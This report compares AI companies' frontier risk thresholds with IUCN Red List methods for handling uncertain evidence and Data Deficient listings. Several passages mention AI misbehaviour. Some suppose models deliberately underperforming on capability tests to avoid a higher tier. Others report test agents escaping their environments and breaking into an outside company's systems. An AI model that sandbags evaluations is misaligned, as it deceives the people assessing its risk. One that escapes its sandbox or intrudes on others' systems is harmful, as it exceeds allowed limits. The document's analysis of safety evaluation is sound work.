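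Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development, which also defines a "highly capable" model, can be met in either of two ways. One is replacing the company's research staff at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of 5. The other is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, whether observed or expected. Anthropic compares the new speed both with the speed it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed significantly to the work. That earlier period must cover at least three model generations.

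Anthropic also explains that doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold in a normal year and would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double speed. A reader who assumed that doubling meant 18-fold would set the threshold far too low. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

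The third example is from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the critical level called Cyber uplift level 1 if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift", meaning enough help with "high impact" attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI.

| Threshold | Terms that a tester can measure | Terms that need judgement |
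|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Whether an exploit works, whether the flaw was unknown, whether a person helped | "Many" systems, "hardened", "critical", "novel" strategies, a "high level" goal |
| Anthropic: automated research and development | A cost ratio of 5, a doubling of speed | "Fully substitute", how to measure overall AI capability, how much of the speed-up comes from automation |
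| Google: Cyber uplift level 1 | None as worded | "Sufficient" uplift, "high impact", "severe scale" |

OpenAI's wording is the easiest of the three to test, because an exploit either works or doesn't. It is harder to decide whether individual results show a threat to "many" systems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, along with benchmark results, and concluded from the whole investigation that the model was Critical. That may well be right, but another company with the same results could have decided that two or three systems were not many. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the Critical threshold for cybersecurity extremely high and the High one vague. It also points out that a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything.

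Anthropic's two numbers look more like Red List thresholds than anything in the other two examples, but neither is easy to apply. The cost ratio can't be calculated until someone has decided that a model does the whole job, including choosing which research to pursue. Measuring the doubling requires a common scale for AI capability over time, and the policy doesn't name one. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is to make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. The measures are not identical, but a company whose research had sped up threefold would probably be over Anthropic's threshold and below OpenAI's fivefold one.

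Google's cyber level is the closest in form to criterion E because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of damage multiplied by its amount. The level therefore describes a risk, whereas OpenAI describes a skill. Unlike criterion E, it specifies no number or time period. In practice Google relies on its early warnings, whose "alert thresholds" can draw on test results and expert opinion. Google can adjust these thresholds if progress speeds up, or if a model sets one off while still far from the critical level. It says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

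Small words can also make a threshold ambiguous. One of Google's levels is for a model that can fully automate the work of "any team" of its researchers who are improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" probably means every such team, but it could mean at least one, and the two readings might be a year or more of progress apart. Another level requires AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no "significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although parts of the work are becoming automated. Without a figure for "substantially", readers can't tell how close current progress is to this level.

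The Red List also contains vague words, which IUCN has defined in guidelines without changing the criteria. The guidelines now specify, for example, what counts as an "exhaustive" survey before assessors declare a species extinct. An AI developer could likewise define "hardened" or "many" without rewriting its framework. The best time to do this is before a model is close to the threshold, because once it is close, each possible definition has an obvious commercial consequence. OpenAI has a convenient opportunity to add definitions, since Axios reported that it is already rewriting its framework.

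### Which of the rules carry over

The Red List's rule that meeting any one criterion is enough would also work well for AI risk tiers. On the Red List, this lets assessors use one criterion when the data for another are missing. OpenAI and Anthropic already let either of two conditions suffice, but they get only part of the benefit because their alternatives mostly describe different dangers or different ways of making the same broad judgement. OpenAI comes closer with AI self-improvement, where either a superhuman research agent, which it calls a leading indicator, or a fivefold speed-up, which it calls a lagging one, is enough. A developer can test the agent early, and the speed-up would show later if the tests had missed something.

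AI schemes have a further reason, not shared by the Red List, to let one high result place a model in a tier. A model may deliberately do badly on a test. If a tier required high results on every indicator, the model could stay below it by doing badly on just one. When one high result is enough, the model has to do badly on all of them convincingly, including any based on evidence from real use.

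False alarms do more harm in AI than on the Red List. No action follows automatically when IUCN wrongly lists a species as Endangered, whereas a wrong Critical rating can delay an AI product for weeks. A sensible adaptation would let one indicator trigger temporary controls at once, then give the developer a short, fixed time to repeat the measurement. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not yet rule out on 7 August that the model was Critical. It tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion.

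When criteria within one area of danger give a model different tiers, it makes sense to use the highest. A model that is Critical at finding security flaws but only High at running whole attacks should count as Critical in cybersecurity. The rule should not extend across areas, because defences against hackers do little to stop someone who wants help with a pathogen. The Red List can give a species a single tier because all five of its criteria concern one outcome, extinction. AI schemes deal with several outcomes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep them separate.

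Scaling by generation length carries over least. IUCN uses three generations of a species for most of its windows, and Anthropic uses at least three generations of models for its baseline, but the likeness is superficial. IUCN scales by generation because long-lived species recover slowly, and nothing similar is true of a model. A developer also decides for itself when to call a model a new generation. If AI research speeds up, generations become shorter, so a window measured in generations would shrink when the developer most needed a stable comparison.

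The idea is useful in that a fixed number of months covers more growth when models scale faster. Suppose a developer wants to retest its models each time their effective scale has grown fourfold. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, that happens about every seven and a half months. At twice that speed, or 81-fold a year, it happens in under four months. Google already allows for more frequent testing when progress threatens its safety margin, though without a formula.

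The AI schemes may have better baselines than the Red List. The Red List's window moves forward with time, so old losses eventually drop out. OpenAI compares the help a model gives would-be makers of biological weapons with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021, and for a similar comparison Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one could find every step small and never reach a threshold. A fixed baseline prevents that, although it gets harder to recreate as people forget how they worked without AI.

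### A possible set of criteria for cybersecurity

The table below sketches what Red List-style criteria for cyberattacks might look like. The numbers are placeholders, and they would need testing on many past models before use. Testers would measure each indicator with the model's safeguards switched off and a fixed budget of computing power, for the same reason that IUCN fixes the size of its grid squares.

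| Indicator | Lower tier | Upper tier | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recently disclosed serious flaws for which the model writes a working exploit alone | 20% | 60% | A new set of flaws every few months, all disclosed after the model's training data end |
| Hardened products, out of a list of 20, in which it finds and exploits an unknown flaw | 1 | 5 | A list chosen by outsiders, and confirmation from the products' makers |
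| Share of defended practice networks in which it reaches its goal from a one-sentence instruction | 10% | 50% | Realistic networks, rebuilt for each round, with working defences |
| Increase in the number of attack tasks that skilled people complete in a week with its help | 2 times | 10 times | A randomised trial with paid participants and a comparison group |
| Real intrusions in which the model did most of the work | 1 | 1 against a hardened target | The developer's own logs, and reports from victims |

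Meeting the threshold on any one indicator would be enough to place a model in a tier, and if the indicators gave different tiers, the highest would apply. For example, a model might exploit 45 per cent of recent flaws, break into 6 of the 20 products and succeed in 30 per cent of the practice networks. Nobody has yet run the trial with people, and there are no known intrusions. The 6 products put the model in the upper tier, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the trial, and anyone who disagrees with the tier can check that result.

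The fourth indicator covers the danger that OpenAI's critic raised, a model that makes people much better attackers without being able to work alone. The last indicator describes something that has already happened in some form. According to OpenAI, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists this incident and the early test results for Astra as two separate signs of growing risk. The two signs concerned different models, but a criterion set could use both kinds of evidence about one model.

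These indicators are only partly independent. A more capable model will tend to do better on all of them because they are meant to track the same danger, but their errors should be independent. Leaked test questions would distort the first indicator and leave the fourth mostly unaffected. However, a model that could recognise tests might deliberately underperform on the first three together, leaving only the trial and the real intrusions to offer much protection.

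The amount of data is also a constraint. OpenAI built an internal test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. That is enough to show that one model is much better than another, but too few to tell whether a model near a threshold has crossed it, because with a true success rate of 60 per cent, chance could move the result by about 21 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 90 flaws. The trial with people would probably be the most expensive part, and it could easily take longer than the time between two model releases.

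### Indicators that wear out

Critics could fairly object that such a table would be out of date within months. A population of 250 mature individuals means much the same in 2026 as it did in 2001, but AI tests have maximum scores, and models reach them quickly. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have met some of the material in training, so it built the new test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of safeguards. OpenAI dropped two older tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model because recent models nearly always pass them. OpenAI also warns that scores in earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones.

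A test that is no longer useful can be replaced without changing the criterion it served. The criterion "Writes working exploits for most serious flaws disclosed in the past three months" can stay in force for years, provided that someone keeps collecting new flaws. Similarly, IUCN kept its criteria unchanged when it added methods to its guidelines for estimating range limits from habitat maps and calculating past declines with better statistical models. OpenAI took the same approach when it replaced its test, and the new test still clearly separated Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol.

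A perfect score is also less of a problem for a threshold than for a ranking. If the threshold is 60 per cent and no test answers have leaked, a model that scores 100 per cent has passed the threshold. The developer needs a harder test only to assess the model for a higher tier.

New flaws may differ in difficulty from old ones, though. If AI tools find and fix the easy flaws first, those that remain will be harder, and a score of 60 per cent in 2027 will represent more skill than the same score in 2026. Developers can correct for this by running a few older models on every new test, since a change in difficulty will also change the older models' scores.

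Another option is a measure that models are unlikely to max out soon. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity should still distinguish between models after they reach top scores on most exams. But like training compute, it is weak evidence of any particular danger, since a model could predict text very well and still be poor at breaking into networks. It would work better as a signal to run the other tests than as a criterion by itself.

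The reply is weaker for biological weapons. Software companies disclose new flaws every week, so testers of hacking skills have a steady supply of fresh problems with known answers. Nobody can ethically produce new pathogens for testing, so testers must rely on written questions, harmless substitute laboratory tasks and trials with volunteers. The questions can leak and the laboratory tasks take months to replace, so the biology criteria would need to rely more on expert judgement and would probably need a wider safety margin below each threshold.

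## Assigning a tier when the evidence is uncertain

The evidence for assigning a tier is seldom as exact as the threshold. Biologists may know only that a fish species' population has fallen by between a third and two-thirds, and an AI developer may have only one trial with a handful of participants. Both still have to choose a tier. IUCN asks assessors to carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation, then choose one tier and record how cautious they were in choosing it.

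### From a range of values to a range of tiers

The procedure has five steps:

1. The assessor writes down a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each quantity.
2. The assessor, or a computer program, applies the criteria to the whole range as well as to the best estimate.
3. This gives a range of plausible tiers, which may contain only one.
4. The assessor chooses one tier from the range, using a stated risk tolerance.
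5. IUCN publishes that tier, and the range goes into the supporting documentation.

In the *Red List Guidelines* (2025), IUCN lets assessors take the plausible range from a statistical calculation, one expert's opinion or a group's consensus, as long as they state and justify the method. For a statistical estimate, IUCN suggests a 90 per cent interval, a figure that its 2019 guidelines did not include.

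Suppose a river fish had about 10,000 mature individuals three generations ago, plausibly between 9,000 and 12,000. Today it has about 5,200, plausibly between 3,600 and 5,850. The best estimate of the reduction is 1 − 5,200/10,000, or 48 per cent. The largest plausible reduction uses the highest past number and the lowest present one, which gives 1 − 3,600/12,000, or 70 per cent. The smallest uses the lowest past number and the highest present one, which gives 1 − 5,850/9,000, or 35 per cent.

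Dams are still blocking the fish's migration, so criterion A2 applies, with its thresholds of 30, 50 and 80 per cent. A reduction of 35 per cent would make the fish Vulnerable and one of 70 per cent would make it Endangered. Under criterion C1 it is Vulnerable at both ends of the range, because even 3,600 is above the 2,500 limit for Endangered. The result is therefore "Vulnerable to Endangered", with Vulnerable as the tier for the best estimate. (If the data were so poor that any tier was plausible, the fish would be Data Deficient.)

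The two counts are not especially inaccurate for fish biology, yet the reduction could be anywhere from 35 to 70 per cent. The range is this wide partly because each end combines the extremes of both counts. If the errors in the two counts are unrelated, both are unlikely to be that large and in opposite directions, so simple arithmetic with ranges tends to overstate the uncertainty.

A range also cannot resolve every kind of uncertainty. More data usually reduce measurement error, but IUCN warns that they may not help if the sample is unrepresentative, such as when an assessor counts fish only in the best stretch of a river. If two assessors disagree because they understand "location" differently, they need a better definition.

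### The fuzzy-number method

Since 2001, IUCN has recommended a method for this arithmetic that Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues proposed in *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (2000). They proposed it because assessors with different attitudes to risk could reach different tiers from the same uncertain data. The method keeps the existing criteria and thresholds and changes only what an assessor can enter.

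The assessor enters a fuzzy number, which is a best estimate with a range around it. Each value in the range has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, a triangle, possibility falls in a straight line from 1 at the best estimate to 0 at each end of the range. If the best estimate is itself a range, the triangle becomes a trapezoid with a flat top. The RAMAS Red List program, which runs the method, also accepts a single number or a plain range.

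For the fish, a reduction of 48 per cent has a possibility of 1. A reduction of 50 per cent has a possibility of (70 − 50)/(70 − 48), or about 0.91. No larger reduction has a higher possibility, so "at least 50 per cent" also gets 0.91, while "below 50 per cent" gets 1. "At least 80 per cent" gets 0. Vulnerable is therefore slightly better supported than Endangered, and Critically Endangered is ruled out. These values are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. According to *Using fuzzy intervals to represent measurement error and scientific uncertainty* (1999), the developers had to invent new definitions for comparing a fuzzy number with a threshold and for combining conditions with "and" and "or".

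Assessors account for disagreement among experts at the first step, using a setting called dispute tolerance. Suppose one expert estimates the fish's reduction at 35 to 50 per cent, a second at 40 to 60 and a third at 45 to 70. An assessor with a dispute tolerance of zero keeps every value that any of them considers plausible, which gives 35 to 70. An assessor with a very high dispute tolerance might keep only the values on which all three overlap, 45 to 50, which would leave almost no support for listing the fish as Endangered. IUCN recommends a low dispute tolerance, in most cases as low as zero. It allows assessors to leave out an extreme opinion that reflects bias, but otherwise the range should show how much the experts disagree.

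That seems the right default for AI too. A developer's staff and its outside testers may disagree about how much a model helps attackers, and averaging their views would hide the disagreement from the people who have to act on it. But a dispute tolerance of zero lets any one expert widen the range, so somebody has to check that extreme opinions come with reasons.

Other researchers have proposed Bayesian networks, which use probabilities in place of fuzzy numbers. The fuzzy method's developers replied in *IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (2012) that this might have merit but would need an explicit and objective way to assign likelihoods from uncertain data. Few assessors have such a method, and fuzzy numbers require less of them, but a possibility of 0.91 is harder to interpret than a 91 per cent chance.

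### Choosing one tier

An assessor with a precautionary attitude (low risk tolerance) treats a species as threatened unless there is good reason to think it is not, while one with an evidentiary attitude (high risk tolerance) does so only on strong evidence of a threat. IUCN has relaxed the standard for precautionary assessors. The 2001 criteria, which IUCN (2012) reissued in a second edition, require the assessor to be certain that the species is not threatened. The current guidelines require only that this be "highly likely". The 2019 guidelines had "highly unlikely", apparently by mistake, which reversed the meaning.

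IUCN wants assessors to be "precautionary but realistic". They should use the plausible range, not only the best estimate, but avoid worst-case reasoning because it leads to unrealistic listings. IUCN suggests a slightly precautionary risk tolerance, perhaps 0.40 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 (most precautionary) to 1 (most evidentiary), and wants the same value used for all species on the global list. A fish's commercial value, its chances of recovery and the cost of saving it must not affect how cautiously an assessor reads the data.

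The effect is easiest to see with a simplified rule. Let a risk tolerance of 0 mean using the worst plausible value, 0.5 the best estimate and 1 the most favourable value, with straight lines in between. (The published method is more complicated.) For the fish, this gives:

| Risk tolerance | Reduction used | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | Endangered |
| 0.25 | 59% | Endangered |
| 0.40 | 52.4% | Endangered |
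| 0.45 | 50.2% | Endangered |
| 0.49 | 48.4% | Vulnerable |
| 0.50 | 48% | Vulnerable |
| 1 | 35% | Vulnerable |

The tier changes at a risk tolerance of about 0.455, which is inside the band that IUCN suggests, so two assessors could both follow the advice and list the fish differently. The guidelines also contain a verbal rule. If the plausible values, excluding extreme ones, qualify a species for two or more threatened tiers, the precautionary approach is to use the higher. The fish is Endangered under that rule. The rule is simpler and probably more consistent, but it doesn't account for how much of the range lies in the higher tier, so a plausible reduction of 35 to 51 per cent would give the same result as one of 35 to 79 per cent.

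There is also a reasonable case for Endangered that doesn't depend on caution. The range for the fish's reduction extends 22 points above the best estimate but only 13 below it, which an assessor who looked only at the best estimate would miss. If the triangle represented probabilities, the chance of a reduction of at least 50 per cent would be 20²/(35 × 22), or about 52 per cent.

Colyvan, Burgman and colleagues (1999), in *The treatment of uncertainty and the structure of the IUCN threatened species*, use degrees of belief, which add up to 1. In their example, the ecologist David Keith assessed the decline of an Australian herb, *Gentiana wingecarribiensis*. He gave a degree of belief of 0.20 to a decline of more than 80 per cent, 0.35 to one of 50 to 80, 0.25 to one of 20 to 50 and 0.20 to anything smaller. (The threshold for Vulnerable was then 20 per cent.) No band has a belief above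 0.5, but the belief that the decline was at least 50 per cent is 0.20 + 0.35, or 0.55, so an assessor who accepts whatever is more likely than not would list the herb as Endangered.

The calculation works only because the tiers are nested, meaning every Critically Endangered species also meets the conditions for Endangered and Vulnerable. If Endangered covered only declines of 50 to 80 per cent, the herb would not qualify for any threatened tier, even though its assessor was 80 per cent sure it belonged in one.

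The same four numbers can lead to very different listings, depending on how much certainty the assessor demands. Colyvan and colleagues mention a rule under which a species counts as Critically Endangered unless the assessor is more than 90 per cent certain that it isn't. The herb would be Critically Endangered under this rule, because the assessor is only 80 per cent certain that it isn't. An assessor who wanted to be 90 per cent sure before calling it threatened would leave it out of the threatened tiers. Because the listing can change when nothing about the plant does, IUCN asks assessors to state their attitude to risk in writing.

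### How assessors have used the method

IUCN's procedure is better on paper than in practice. The post *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020) relays Akçakaya's account of how assessors were handling uncertainty two decades after his paper. The Red List database had a module that ran his method, but assessors did not have to use it, and he was still trying to make it compulsory. Academics liked to argue about 90 or 95 per cent intervals, although almost no species had enough data to calculate either. Some assessors preferred not to think about uncertainty at all. When using a related method to estimate whether a species was already extinct, assessors seemed to choose narrower ranges than was prudent, though he said this was hard to know for sure.

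Overconfident ranges are a serious problem for the method, because changing the risk tolerance can only move the result among the tiers that the range includes. If the fish's assessor had entered 44 to 49 per cent, even the most precautionary setting would have given Vulnerable.

A whole field can change its attitude, however. In *Overfishing and climate change elevate extinction risk of endemic sharks and rays*, Pollom, Cheok and colleagues (2024) assessed 70 species that live only in the southwest Indian Ocean and nearby waters. They write that earlier assessments had been evidentiary because people worried the criteria would exaggerate the risk to commercially fished species. Later research found that Red List tiers agree well with fisheries' assessments of fish stocks, so Pollom's team adopted the precautionary but realistic attitude. They had long-term data from research trawls for 17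 species. For the rest, they could still ask whether known or suspected fishing overlapped with the depths and places where a species lives, and whether its biology made it slow to recover.

Pollom and colleagues placed 13 of the 70 species in the threatened tiers and 33 in Least Concern. Precaution did not push every species in this group into a higher tier, but we can't tell from one group whether it crowds the higher tiers in general. They also tried to decide each tier without considering the consequences of the listing. For example, a threatened tier might restrict a fishery, and a lower one might end a ban on keeping the animals.

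### AI decisions made without a firm answer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards to models because they couldn't show that the models were below a threshold. This is a precautionary attitude, although neither company gave its risk tolerance as a number.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model.

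The system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a result that fits the Red List procedure unusually well. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, each with a margin of 13 points. The model therefore multiplied the average score by about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a multiple of 5 or more would add significant risk.

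The best estimate was thus on the safe side of the lower line. But the same arithmetic as for the fish gives a lowest plausible improvement of 50/38, or 1.3 times, and a highest of 76/12, or 6.3 times. The range takes in both of Anthropic's lines. Under the simplified rule above, a risk tolerance of about 0.46 or lower would put Opus 4 over the 2.8 line. Anthropic's decision looks overcautious from the best estimate alone, but on this trial it was only about as cautious as IUCN wants its assessors to be. (The trial was one of several tests, and a range that combines both extremes is probably too wide.)

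In response, Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model's weights and added classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous biology and similar subjects. It said it might remove or adjust these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It does not seem to have published a conclusion either way. When Anthropic explained the rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it described a broader version of the same problem. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

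OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI, its models were approaching the High threshold in June 2025, when it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. The safeguards for ChatGPT agent included training to refuse dangerous requests and constant automated monitoring for biological misuse. In August 2025, with the question still unsettled, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High on the same precautionary grounds.

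After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused work that fell short of the new security rules, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as writing, "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution." Constantin is less impressed, pointing out that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks.

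Twenty-five days after that announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The added evidence included an incident during testing in which the model, while working on recently disclosed browser flaws, found two others that nobody had known about and used them in its attack. Experts also watched it go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Cybersecurity was the case OpenAI could resolve because one working attack on a hardened system is strong evidence. For biological weapons, a developer has only indirect tests, and more of the same evidence may not help much. If a planning exercise is a poor guide to what people could do in a laboratory, running it with ten times as many participants makes the result more precise but doesn't make it a better guide.

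The cybersecurity case also resolved in the easier direction, with evidence that the model was over the threshold. A tester can show that with one or two striking results. To show that a model is below a threshold, a tester has to argue that it performed as well as it could, and that no other prompt or tool, and no larger budget, would have worked. Precautionary tier assignments in AI will therefore often be confirmed or left unresolved, and will seldom be shown to be unnecessary.

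### Whether to publish a range and a risk tolerance

The Red List shows one tier beside each species' name, and IUCN admits that the listing alone gives no idea of how uncertain it is. The range of possible tiers is in the documentation. The 1999 fuzzy-number paper suggests that reducing the result to one category is unnecessary and may be counterproductive. An AI developer has to choose one tier, because it must either switch on the ASL-3 safeguards or leave them off, but it could publish the range as well.

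This would have been informative for Claude Opus 4. "ASL-3" can describe a model just short of Anthropic's 2.8-times threshold or one far beyond it, and a government deciding whether to prepare for AI-assisted attacks would want to know which. Without extra testing, Anthropic could have included a line such as "improvement of 2.5 times, plausibly 1.3 to 6.3, treated as over the threshold". That would also have shown that the trial was too small to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold.

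OpenAI's statements gave readers less information. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with both a 5 per cent and a 95 per cent chance that Astra was Critical. A reader in early August could infer a range of High to Critical, but not which end OpenAI thought more likely. For ChatGPT agent, the absence of definitive evidence likewise leaves open whether OpenAI's experts were evenly split or thought High improbable. Publishing each expert's estimate would have answered that and let outsiders check the estimates later. If a company gives each of ten models a 30 per cent chance of being over the threshold and nine turn out to be over it, its experts are too optimistic.

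Such numbers could seem more precise than they are, particularly where the threshold contains a vague word such as "many". A probability of 60 per cent would then reflect both what the experts know about the model and how they interpret the word. The ranges may also be too narrow. Red List assessors may be overconfident even with no product to sell, and a developer that wants to release a model has an obvious incentive to be overconfident.

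A published risk tolerance would probably be more useful than the range, because it would also apply to the next model. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over the weapons threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Nine months later, it found it difficult to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its AI research thresholds, but decided that the model had not. Both decisions may be right, since the evidence and the dangers were different. But without a stated risk tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic applied the same standard to a threshold that would be more burdensome to cross.

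AI developers should set a separate risk tolerance for each area of danger rather than copy IUCN's single value, because missing a threshold for pathogens could lead to far more deaths than missing one for fraud. They should set each tolerance before testing begins and state it in terms a reader can apply, such as "We will treat a model as over the threshold unless our assessors are at least 90 per cent sure that it is not." OpenAI and Anthropic could debate whether 90 is the right figure, but they couldn't quietly change it for a model they were eager to release.

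### Whether precaution should lapse

A precautionary tier burdens users even when it is justified. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including pauses in legitimate work not directly related to cybersecurity. If the precaution never ends, users face this friction indefinitely, and people gradually come to read a label that means "possibly dangerous" as a finding that the model is dangerous.

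The argument for an expiry date is that it would make the developer reassess the model. Without one, a company that has already installed the safeguards has little reason to pay for a difficult trial that will most likely produce more ambiguity. But automatic expiry would reward developers for not testing. A developer that disliked the safeguards could wait for the date and then remove them, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

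A species that IUCN has listed as a precaution does not drop to Least Concern just because its assessment is out of date and nobody has surveyed it since. IUCN asks for re-evaluation at appropriate intervals, and if a species no longer meets the criterion that put it in its tier, the assessor must check all the criteria before moving it.

AI developers could keep safeguards in place until evidence supports removing them, but let the statement that a threshold "cannot be ruled out," which justifies the safeguards, expire after a fixed period. The period might be six months, the interval Anthropic adopted for its evaluations in 2024. By then the developer would have to publish a finding that the model is over the threshold, that it is below, or that the question is still open. To renew the statement, the developer would have to describe the tests it had run since the last decision and the result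 that would settle the question.

Astra would have met such a deadline easily. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent might not have, and by the end of six months their developers had newer models. The renewal could then apply to the newest model that is at least as capable, since a firm answer about an old model becomes less useful each month. Renewals might become a formality, but a developer that renewed twice with no new evidence would be publicly admitting that its tests can't answer the question. Outsiders could then press it to find better tests or rewrite the threshold.

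## Recording that the evidence is insufficient

For roughly one in seven species on the Red List, assessors decided that they knew too little to narrow the choice even to two tiers, and that any tier they picked would be a guess. IUCN lists these species as Data Deficient. AI schemes have no tier quite like this, though developers often have test results that would justify one.

### What Data Deficient means

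A species is Data Deficient when the information on its population and distribution is too poor for an assessor to judge its extinction risk, directly or indirectly. It can still be well studied in other ways. Chemists might have studied a frog's poison for decades without anyone counting the frogs or mapping where they live.

Before listing a species as Data Deficient, IUCN requires the assessor to consider all five criteria and document what prevents the use of each one. If the assessor has skipped even one, the species stays Not Evaluated. Least Concern, by contrast, means the assessor has evidence that the species is not close to a threatened tier.

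The category also doesn't cover every very uncertain case. Assessors can use it if both Least Concern and Critically Endangered are plausible. If the plausible tiers run only from Near Threatened upwards, assessors must choose one of those tiers based on their risk tolerance.

A lack of sightings is evidence that a species is rare only if people have looked where it lives, as two birds in the 2010 edition of the *Red List Guidelines* show. Collectors took two specimens of the New Caledonian lorikeet in 1859, and people have reported the bird only a couple of times since. IUCN still listed it as Critically Endangered, because birdwatchers would probably have seen it if more than 50 were left. The Red Sea swallow is known from one bird, found dead at a lighthouse off Sudan in 1984. Nobody knows where the species lives, so the lack of sightings doesn't show that it is rare, and IUCN listed it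 as Data Deficient.

Assessors are often tempted to use the Data Deficient category too freely, and the current *Red List Guidelines* tell them to use it only when "there is really no alternative". If they have data from only part of a species' range, they should try several assumptions about the rest and report the results as a range of values. If they lack data from the distant past, they can use criterion A4, whose window can include the recent past and the near future. A long gap since a species was last recorded may itself justify a threatened tier.

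In 2016, IUCN added a section on when not to use the Data Deficient category. Mike Hoffmann, a senior scientist with the Species Survival Commission, told the science magazine Undark (2016) that the category had tended to be "a bit of a dumping ground". Assessors could use it when Least Concern might understate the danger and Vulnerable might seem to exaggerate it.

### Types and numbers of Data Deficient species

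Since 2008 IUCN has let assessors flag why a species is Data Deficient. There were originally three flags:

- **Unknown provenance.** The Bogotá sunangel is a hummingbird known from a single skin that someone bought in Bogotá in 1909. Traders there also sold birds from as far away as Ecuador.
- **Uncertain taxonomic status.** One South African millipede may be the same species as another that biologists had already named.
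- **Insufficient information.** The Red Sea swallow belongs here.

In 2011 IUCN narrowed the flag for taxonomic uncertainty. It now applies only when doubt about whether something is a species explains why the data are missing, as when the only two specimens may be hybrids. By 2019 IUCN had dropped the flag for insufficient information, which would have applied to nearly every case. The remaining flags are useful because they point to different remedies. For example, a survey team can't look for the sunangel until somebody works out where the skin came from.

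The share of assessed species listed as Data Deficient rose at first but has fallen for the past decade. Akçakaya and colleagues attribute the fall to better data and guidance. The addition of many plants to the Red List may also have contributed, because if few of them are Data Deficient, the share would fall without any species leaving the category. *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* reports that 16,355 of 112,432 species, or 15 per cent, are Data Deficient, and NatureServe, an American conservation data organisation, gives 14 per cent.

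### Predicting their risk

Several teams have tried to estimate how many of these species are threatened. The broadest attempt is by Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022), in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*. They took 28,363 species with known tiers and used three quarters of them to train a machine-learning model and the rest to test it. The model could use more than 400 predictors, including each species' taxonomic group, range size and the human pressures within its range. They then applied the model to 7,699 Data Deficient species that had range maps.

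The model classed 4,336 of the Data Deficient species it assessed, or 56 per cent, as threatened, compared with 28 per cent of species with known tiers. It classed 85 per cent of the Data Deficient amphibians as threatened. If the predictions are right, the threatened share would rise from 39 to 47 per cent for all amphibians, from 26 to 31 per cent for mammals and from 19 to 25 per cent for reptiles.

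The model correctly classified 85 per cent of the species held back for testing. When it classed a species as not threatened, it was right in 92 or 93 per cent of cases, but when it classed one as threatened, it was right in only 60 per cent of cases for marine species and 67 per cent for others.

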